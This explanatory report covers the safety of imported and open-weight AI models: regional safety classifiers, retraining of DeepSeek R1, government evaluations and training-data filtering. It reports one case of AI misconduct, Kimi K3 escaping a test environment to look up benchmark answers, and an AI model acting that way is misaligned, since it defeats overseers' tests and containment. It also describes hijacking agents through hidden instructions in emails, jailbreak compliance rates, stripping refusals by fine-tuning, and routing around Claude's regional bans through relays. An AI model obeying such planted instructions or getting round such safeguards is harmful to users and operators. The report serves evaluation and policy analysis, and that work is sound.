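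The classifiers that companies run alongside their models have the same difficulty. Tasawong and colleagues tested a range of classifiers and general models in this role, scoring them from 0 to 100 by how well they caught harmful text without raising false alarms. Scores averaged five to six points lower in the regional languages than in English, and were worst in Tamil and Burmese. OpenAI's moderation service, which customers can use to screen text, caught essentially none of the harmful Burmese prompts in the general set at the threshold the researchers used. OpenAI may protect its own products with other classifiers. Still, a developer that keeps its weights private and inspects every request gains little from doing so if its classifier can't classify the request reliably.

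Some apparent failures come from different ideas of what is harmful. The researchers counted a text as unsafe if it failed the usual standards or was inappropriate to a country's traditions or regulations. Annotators from Thailand objected to a post insisting that sky lanterns don't disturb flights, a claim that raises physical safety concerns in any country. Those from Myanmar labelled as unsafe a request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism. An American developer might well consider that post legitimate opinion and want its model to write it.

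Some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not, so the researchers created a "sensitive" category for items without a clear majority. A low score on the cultural parts of this test can mean either that a refusal failed in translation or that the developer never intended the model to refuse.

### Safeguards that importers add

Importers can put their own classifier in front of a downloaded model and decide what it should block, so they do not have to rely on the developer's safeguards. AI Singapore has released such classifiers for Southeast Asia, and *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were made.

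The team had language models write requests and answers about local food, festivals, politics and other subjects, then label each as safe, sensitive or harmful. They had a model label each item ten times and used the variation in its labels to capture doubtful cases. This produced 870,000 examples for each regional language. Native speakers checked a sample of 3,200 and found about 8 percent to be both poorly written and poorly labelled, most of them in Burmese.

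The largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 out of 100 at recognising harmful requests in the team's cultural tests and 75.2 at recognising harmful answers. Google's ShieldGemma scored 75.1 and 55.2. SEA-Guard's scores differed by less than one point across the regional languages. The comparison probably favours SEA-Guard somewhat, because the same researchers built the model and wrote the benchmark, and would have had similar ideas of harm in mind for both. A model that scores in the seventies also still makes many mistakes.

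The team chose not to start from an existing classifier such as ShieldGemma or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because they could not tell what safety policies its developer had trained into it. They still relied on foreign weights, building the two smaller SEA-Guard models on SEA-LION models derived from Qwen and the largest on Gemma 3.

Adding a classifier can make the whole system considerably safer. In their earlier work, Tasawong and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1 70B and had it block any request it flagged as harmful. The share of safe answers rose from 85.4 to 95.0 percent. When they instead passed flagged requests to the model with an instruction to be careful, the share rose only to 91.4 percent, but users received a real answer more often. An importer can choose between these settings, whereas a customer of a closed service usually has to accept the provider's choice.

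Regional training can help with safety even when that was not its purpose. Tasawong and colleagues asked three general models to classify culturally sensitive requests, then repeated the test with an instruction to consider the relevant country's norms. The instruction raised a SEA-LION model's score by 7.3 points in the regional languages but slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, presumably because they had too little information about those norms to apply them.

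Importers can choose whether to use these safeguards, but building them requires people who can write and check examples in each language. Ng and colleagues designed their third-generation SEA-LION models to work in Lao and Khmer as well as the larger regional languages. Neither SEA-Guard's training data nor the test set covers Lao or Khmer, because the researchers could not find annotators for Laos or Cambodia who met their requirements.

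## DeepSeek's R1 hosted outside China

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, with downloadable weights. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes it as approaching the abilities of leading American models of this kind at a much lower cost. That made R1 attractive abroad, but companies that adopted it had to decide what to do about its restrictions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 because of these restrictions, whereas AI Singapore retrained foreign models mostly to improve their command of local languages.

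### What stayed on DeepSeek's servers and what came with the weights

Many people first used R1 through DeepSeek's own app, which sends every message to the company's servers. Oneindia's *IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw On China's DeepSeek* notes that, under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores the data it collects on servers in China. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security, partly because of this data flow. The app also filtered answers. Users saw it begin to write about a forbidden subject, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and then replace the text with an apology.

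None of this applied to people who ran the weights on their own machines, and the weights' MIT licence set no limits on use.

However, DeepSeek had also trained some political restrictions into the model itself, separate from the filter. Perplexity's staff found that R1 either refused to answer a sensitive question or took a pro-China line, according to eWeek. This can affect users with no interest in Chinese politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

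| What DeepSeek supplied | Where it was | What happens when someone else hosts R1 unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of users' data in China | DeepSeek's servers | Ends; the new host decides where data goes |
| Filter that withdraws answers | DeepSeek's servers | Ends |
| Terms of service and the power to close accounts | DeepSeek's contract and servers | End; the new host may set its own terms |
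| Refusals and slanted answers on Chinese politics | Weights | Remain |
| Refusals to help with crime | Weights | Remain, but are easy to get round |

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its modified version of R1 on 18 February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. In a blog post that eWeek quotes, Perplexity's staff wrote that they could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

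*R1 1776*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, outlines the method. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the CCP censors and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It then fine-tuned R1 on examples that included valid written reasoning as well as answers, so that the model would learn to reason through sensitive questions.

To test R1 1776, Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, again in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. According to the model's information page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity also checked that its mathematics and reasoning had not suffered. The fine-tuning could also have changed how often the model refuses to write malware, but these tests don't measure that.

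### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025, aiming to make the model more likely to discuss politics and less likely to cause harm. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training the model on about 350,000 examples in several languages, covering topics where people had reported biases, and on 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests, taken from Tulu 3, a public collection.

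Microsoft used R1 to generate the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the model's listing on Microsoft's cloud service. R1 could therefore produce usable answers on at least some censored topics under the right conditions, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained it not to output information it still contained. R1 probably lacked information on other topics, since Microsoft also describes filling gaps in what it contained.

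In the announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3 percent of prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times R1's rate, which implies that R1 responded to about 45 percent. On an internal measure of satisfaction with the answers, MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. The satisfaction score is useful because a model can respond to every prompt and still repeat the official Chinese account.

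In Microsoft's test, R1 1776 had about the same response rate as MAI-DS-R1. This gives some outside support to Perplexity's claim that it removed the political refusals, and Microsoft, a competitor, had no obvious reason to favor Perplexity. The claims about MAI-DS-R1, however, rest on Microsoft's tests of its own model.

Microsoft also says it improved R1's protections against harm. The model's page on OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies sell access to models they host, mentions better results on harm-mitigation tests (OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*), but this wording probably comes from Microsoft too.

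### India's plan for domestic servers

India's government was mainly worried about where users' data would go. On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced that Indian servers would soon host DeepSeek's model. His staff had already worked out the number of servers and the capacity they would need (Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek*, 2025). Vaishnaw compared the plan to India's hosting of Meta's Llama and said it would address data privacy (Udayavani's *DeepSeek to be hosted on Indian servers soon*).

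India had a programme that could support this, the IndiaAI Mission. Pathak writes in *China's Quiet Push in India* that it had a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion, and was buying 18,693 specialised processors for companies and researchers to use.

Vaishnaw was right that domestic hosting keeps data from going to China, but it doesn't remove the model's political training. An Indian student who asked an unmodified R1 about the disputed Himalayan border could still get Beijing's version of events, from a service the Indian government had endorsed.

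India's government promised to check security before hosting the model (Patel, 2025, *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says*). Such checks could find software that contacts outside machines, but they would miss political slants unless someone wrote questions to look for them. To remove any slants it found, India would need to retrain the model, as Perplexity and Microsoft did. Vaishnaw also said that India was building its own model, which would let it choose the training from the start.

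### The American evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the most detailed government tests of what importers inherit from DeepSeek. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by December 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI.

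CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the others. DeepSeek's filter and servers therefore didn't affect its models' results, and any political bias that CAISI found in them must have been in the weights.

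One group of tests measured how easily agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, could be hijacked. CAISI defines hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in data the agent may read. For instance, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might find a message with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

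CAISI also asked the models for help with harmful activities. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including romance frauds. These figures measure how often the models comply when a user tries to get around their refusals, so they don't show that R1-0528 would have answered 94 percent of the same requests without a jailbreak.

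CAISI's political tests used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. iHLS, an Israeli security news site, reports that DeepSeek's models did so in both English and Chinese.

### How far to trust the evaluator

CAISI has a national interest in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" in the systems of America's adversaries. When NIST released the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Taken literally, his conclusion would also apply to a French hospital that relies on GPT-5.

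Eric Hartford, a developer known for publishing models without refusals, called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he points out that there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models. This is a fair answer to people who describe the weights themselves as a spying tool, but it doesn't address the findings on hijacking and jailbreaks, because a model with no hidden code can still be easy to manipulate.

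GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI had to test them through a service, where the developer's classifiers may have blocked some requests. DeepSeek's models had only their refusal training. The test is therefore poor evidence of whether DeepSeek trains its models less carefully than American companies do. It is more useful to an importer deciding between a closed American service and a self-hosted Chinese model, because that importer would face the same difference in safeguards.

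The political test used only a list of CCP narratives, so it could not reveal whether GPT-5 has an American slant on, say, the invasion of Iraq. The report presents its findings as preliminary, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

CAISI has since published some results that favour Chinese developers, which makes it harder to dismiss its work as propaganda. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It reported no tests of V4 Pro's refusals or its answers to political questions.

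### Later Chinese models

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that again examined political answers. It used more questions than before, so the scores are not comparable with those from September. CAISI reported that Kimi's answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the CCP talking points in the test, a score similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In English, Kimi's answers matched only 7 percent, and the model was also relatively uncensored in Spanish and Arabic.

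Even the most censored models repeated only about a quarter of the talking points. But the difference between languages could easily mislead an importer. A Singaporean company might test Kimi in English, find little wrong with it, and then offer it to Mandarin speakers, who would get much more of the Chinese government's official position.

Some newer models seem to resist hijacking better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model it tested. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

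GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with computer attacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

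CAISI tested these Chinese models without added classifiers, as an importer might run them, and warned that the developers' own APIs could give different results. It also called its figures a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models, because it had not tested versions with the refusals removed.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, so the result depends less on one government. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

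CAISI published an assessment of Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026 and found it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got round the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and it was also comparing a closed service with an open-weight model. Still, the results suggest that GLM-5.2's partial resistance to jailbreaks was not a lasting improvement.

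### Whether political refusals can go while misuse refusals stay

China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that undermines national unity. A Chinese regulator would therefore see a chatbot that argues for Taiwan's independence as failing a safety requirement, much as if it had explained how to commit fraud. The House committee agrees that DeepSeek's model censors information "pursuant to Chinese law" but regards this as covert manipulation. The rules apply to services for the public in China, but DeepSeek published the model's weights for everyone, so training that suits those rules also reached users in countries with no such law.

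Refusals to help with fraud or malware are much less controversial than political refusals, and Chinese regulators and foreign importers both want them. Microsoft said it aimed to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions" in MAI-DS-R1 while improving protection from harm. This assumes that Microsoft could change R1's political refusals without damaging its misuse refusals.

Some evidence suggests that political censorship and refusal of harmful requests are separate behaviours. R1-0528 was the most politically censored model that CAISI had tested, yet with a common jailbreak it complied with almost every request for help with a crime. If both behaviours came from a general tendency to refuse, a heavily censored model should resist misuse better. Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers also changed sharply with the language of the question, which suggests that they depend on fairly specific training.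 Neither result is conclusive, because CAISI used jailbreaks in the misuse tests and measured slant as well as refusal in the political ones.

Microsoft's results are more direct evidence. Microsoft says it removed nearly all of R1's political refusals and strengthened the same model's protections against harm. An importer with enough political and safety examples can apparently remove the political refusals without losing those protections. But Microsoft added its 110,000 safety examples at the same time, so its results can't show whether the political training alone would have weakened R1's refusals to help with misuse.

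R1 1776 could help to settle this, because Perplexity set out only to remove the censorship. A researcher could send the same plainly worded malicious requests to R1 and R1 1776 and see whether R1 1776 complied more often. Jailbroken requests would be less informative. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94 percent of them, so the original R1 probably had little resistance to lose.

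Importers who want to change a model in this way also have to decide which refusals count as political. Microsoft could choose to unblock questions about Taiwan and block questions about malware. The choice is less obvious for criticism of a religion or a royal family, on which annotators in Southeast Asia disagreed with one another and probably with American developers. A government could use Microsoft's method to replace Beijing's restrictions with its own.

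The work also has to start again with each new model. DeepSeek released R1-0528 about six weeks after Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, and Microsoft's changes did not carry over to it. Since 12 December 2025, no company on OpenRouter has offered MAI-DS-R1.

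## Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving hacking material out before release

A developer that can't rely on refusals after release can try to keep dangerous material out of training, so that the model never acquires dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this with hacking material in October 2026, before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on the Kimi blog on 23 October and published its weights in November. According to the announcement, the company made the model by training its predecessor, Kimi K3, much further on hundreds of kinds of task. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

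The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. The company removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of leaving out hacking material with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without removing this material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81.0 percent. *Moonshot releases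 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test and V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent.

The released model therefore failed twice as often as the unfiltered build. But it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement the new training would have brought.

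Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had not promised to make the model bad at hacking. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filtering also put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test, which the unfiltered build would have led.

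### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Refusal training usually comes late, when a model has already learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning tends to change a model's behavior superficially and rarely changes its underlying abilities. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals only has to train the model to comply, and the training examples need not contain much dangerous information because the model already has it.

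If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to find it, check it and train the model on a large amount of it. That may require the expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tested this idea on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological weapons.

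The researchers' filter began with a word search, using a list of terms that a Llama model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents passed. A small classifier then screened the rest to determine which to discard. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, between 8 and 10 percent of the total.

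The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Such questions can overstate what a model knows. For example, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and made a harder version in which a model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their ability in unrelated subjects.

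The researchers then attacked the models. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles how a model internally processes dangerous material.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Further training on text about the missing subject | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
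| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Further training and the passage together | Fails | Fails |

A step is one adjustment of the weights, and 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier protections. The result for ordinary text should reassure importers with harmless aims. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on case notes may accidentally weaken its refusals, but is unlikely to give it knowledge of biological weapons that it never had.

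The team also tried to strengthen the filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the training data. This had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

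### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Connecting it to a search engine can supply some of the missing facts, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read the same search results without the model. For closed models this weakness could be useful, because a provider could open a database of sensitive research to trusted customers only. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the models against either further training or supplied passages alone, but not against both together.

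A requirement of 10,000 steps is not a very high barrier either. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

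The experiment also used small models that had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Larger models may be better at working out missing facts from related ones, so the results may not apply to them.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Filtering seems to work for some kinds of dangerous behaviour and not for others. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. A model can be rude or follow a criminal's instructions without knowing such facts.

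Hacking depends partly on specialised facts, such as how a particular protection works, and partly on skills that ordinary programmers also use, such as understanding how programs use memory, reading unfamiliar code and correcting mistakes until something works. Moonshot deliberately kept the general programming tasks, so it is not surprising that most of the hacking skill survived. Its test also gave the model the source code and a hint. This resembles the biology test in which the model could read a passage containing the answer and filtering gave no protection.

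Moonshot also removed material at a later stage than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the text before training began. It built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Leaving hacking material out of the later training could not remove what K3 had learned, so K3.1 Pro had less training in hacking rather than none.

Moonshot does not appear to have published any test of whether further training restores the lost 9.5 points. A modest amount of training might be enough, since the model already has most of the underlying skills and public write-ups of software attacks are much easier to find than instructions for biological weapons. But fine-tuning a model of nearly three trillion weights requires a lot of hardware, and far fewer people could attempt it than could strip the refusals from Llama 3.3.

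Outside researchers can try this now that they have the weights, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison exactly because the company has published neither the test nor the unfiltered build. Still, few developers have released a comparison of filtered and unfiltered builds. Maier suggests asking other developers, including those of closed models, to release one.

### AISI's test of the released model

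AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares K3.1 Pro with a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. AISI tested both models on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

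One of the ranges imitates a small company's network, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that three of ten runs on one range succeeded, at about $42 per success. When CAISI and AISI tested the older K3 in July on a network without active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models reached 28.5. The networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but K3.1 Pro was clearly much more capable than K3 despite the filtering.

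K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks. AISI used it through an API, as Moonshot offers it, so neither the model's refusal training nor any checks on the server stopped the attacks. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards to measure what the model could do, but an ordinary customer would have to get past them to get the same help.

Moonshot aimed to stay behind the frontier, and in a narrow sense it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was already about four months old. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. But criminals can more easily use a capability when anybody can download a model that has it than when it is available only behind a developer's safeguards. Releasing K3.1 Pro may therefore have given many attackers a better tool than they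 had before, without advancing the frontier.

AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not with the unfiltered build, so its results provide little evidence about whether the filtering was worthwhile.

### Testing what an attacker could make of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model, a developer can also estimate how dangerous it could become in an attacker's hands. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

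For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. This combined further training with outside information, much like the attack that defeated every defence in the Deep Ignorance experiment. For cybersecurity, they trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text.

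Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety rules treat a model's abilities in these fields as seriously dangerous. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

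This kind of test has an advantage over measuring refusals because its result doesn't depend on a safeguard that users can remove. OpenAI also knew the model well and had more computing power than most attackers, so its estimate was probably realistic for an ordinary criminal group in 2025.

However, this kind of test can't establish the worst case. It gives only a lower bound, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, because someone else may find a better method. Attackers can keep trying for years after the release, with newer training techniques, better search tools and help from stronger models. OpenAI also tested only two fields and set the danger threshold itself.

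OpenAI and Moonshot both judged their releases partly by what other models could already do. This standard makes sense for a single release, because a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get does little extra harm, but it becomes looser over time. Every new closed model raises the level that the next open-weight model may reach, even if nobody has shown that the new level is safe. AISI's results fit this pattern, since the gap between closed and open-weight models has stayed fairly steady while the models anyone can download have become more skilled.

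### The dispute over restricting open weights

People who want tighter limits on open weights point out first that a release is permanent. AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind closed ones as advance notice of when the same skills will be available without protections. Governments and companies can use those months to fix software, but they have less time if open-weight developers catch up faster.

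Moonshot is also under political pressure. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. That accusation concerns how Moonshot trains its models rather than what people do with them, so stricter enforcement of the chip ban could slow the next Kimi but would not affect copies of K3.1 Pro. In August K3 attracted more scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Concern about hacking tools extends to China, whose draft export controls would restrict AI that finds software flaws.

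Moonshot argues that open release benefits security, according to AsiaOne, because more organisations can use open-weight models to inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. It also wants these abilities to spread gradually. With open weights, a hospital could, for instance, check its patient database for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. But finding a flaw helps only if someone can fix it, and organisations with old software often lack the staff. AISI tested how well K3.1 Pro attacks networks, but that doesn't show how much it would help defenders.

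In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly against restriction from the perspective of importing countries. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. China and the United States had nearly as many such locations as the rest of the world combined. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can adapt AI to their needs without sending data abroad.

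Gomes expects that if governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, people would use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Authorities might then see less of what people do with AI. His evidence comes mostly from related areas, such as the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions make people less safe overall, because a rule that many evade may still stop most casual misuse.

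Gomes also points out that closed models have the same weakness if their developers offer fine-tuning. Researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. However, OpenAI can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning or stop offering the service, neither of which it can do with gpt-oss.

Gomes would rather build controls into AI chips so that they could record training runs and limit unauthorised work, with an international body overseeing the system. He acknowledges that existing chips would be a problem during the transition. Importers might also object that they would be exchanging dependence on foreign AI companies for dependence on foreign chipmakers and whoever sets the chips' rules.

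The two sides also have reason to disagree about what governments should test. Since users can remove refusals, measuring how often an open-weight model refuses is arguably pointless, and a good score could create false confidence. On this view, evaluators should test how capable the model is with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did. That is the right test for deciding whether to release the weights, but an importer also needs to know how the unmodified model behaves. A bank that lets K3.1 Pro operate software on its internal network has good reason to care that the model refused none of AISI's tasks, because an outsider who hijacked it with a malicious email might be able to make it attack the bank from the inside.

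## Reselling Claude in China against Anthropic's ban

Unlike Moonshot, Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, and it doesn't allow anyone in China to use Claude. Many people there buy access through relay servers anyway.

### Anthropic's country list and ownership rule

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries where people may use Claude. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on it. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, because some Chinese companies had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. The ban now covers any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates.

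Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the change mainly by Chinese law, which can compel companies to share data or work with the intelligence services even if their staff would rather not. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build tools that end up with the Chinese military. Anthropic also feared that such companies would distil Claude and compete with American companies, and said it wanted powerful AI to "advance democratic interests".

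These reasons concern who controls the customer, not what the customer asks Claude to do. A chemist in Shanghai who uses Claude to correct the English in a paper breaks the country rule, though Anthropic would allow the same request from Seoul. Anthropic made this rule itself, although Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the exclusion to the US government. The government's June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 was a separate measure.

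*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists the basic checks on new accounts: a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Okta, a company that sells login software, Anthropic also built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, but planned to remove it because Anthropic had developed other methods.

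*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around restrictions on Claude. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection. If the reports are right, the ownership rule failed to keep out two of the companies it most obviously covers.

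### Who sells access, and at what price

The trade is fairly open. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude and other American models, an occupant told The Information for its article *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Resellers advertise on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, and take payment in yuan, according to Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

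Qian describes a supply chain in which almost nobody runs every stage. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide phone numbers and payment cards. Relay operators forward customers' requests through these accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies. Some customers buy wholesale and resell.

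Customers typically pay 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic charges. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked 49 relays by price and found median discounts above 94 percent at each of the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

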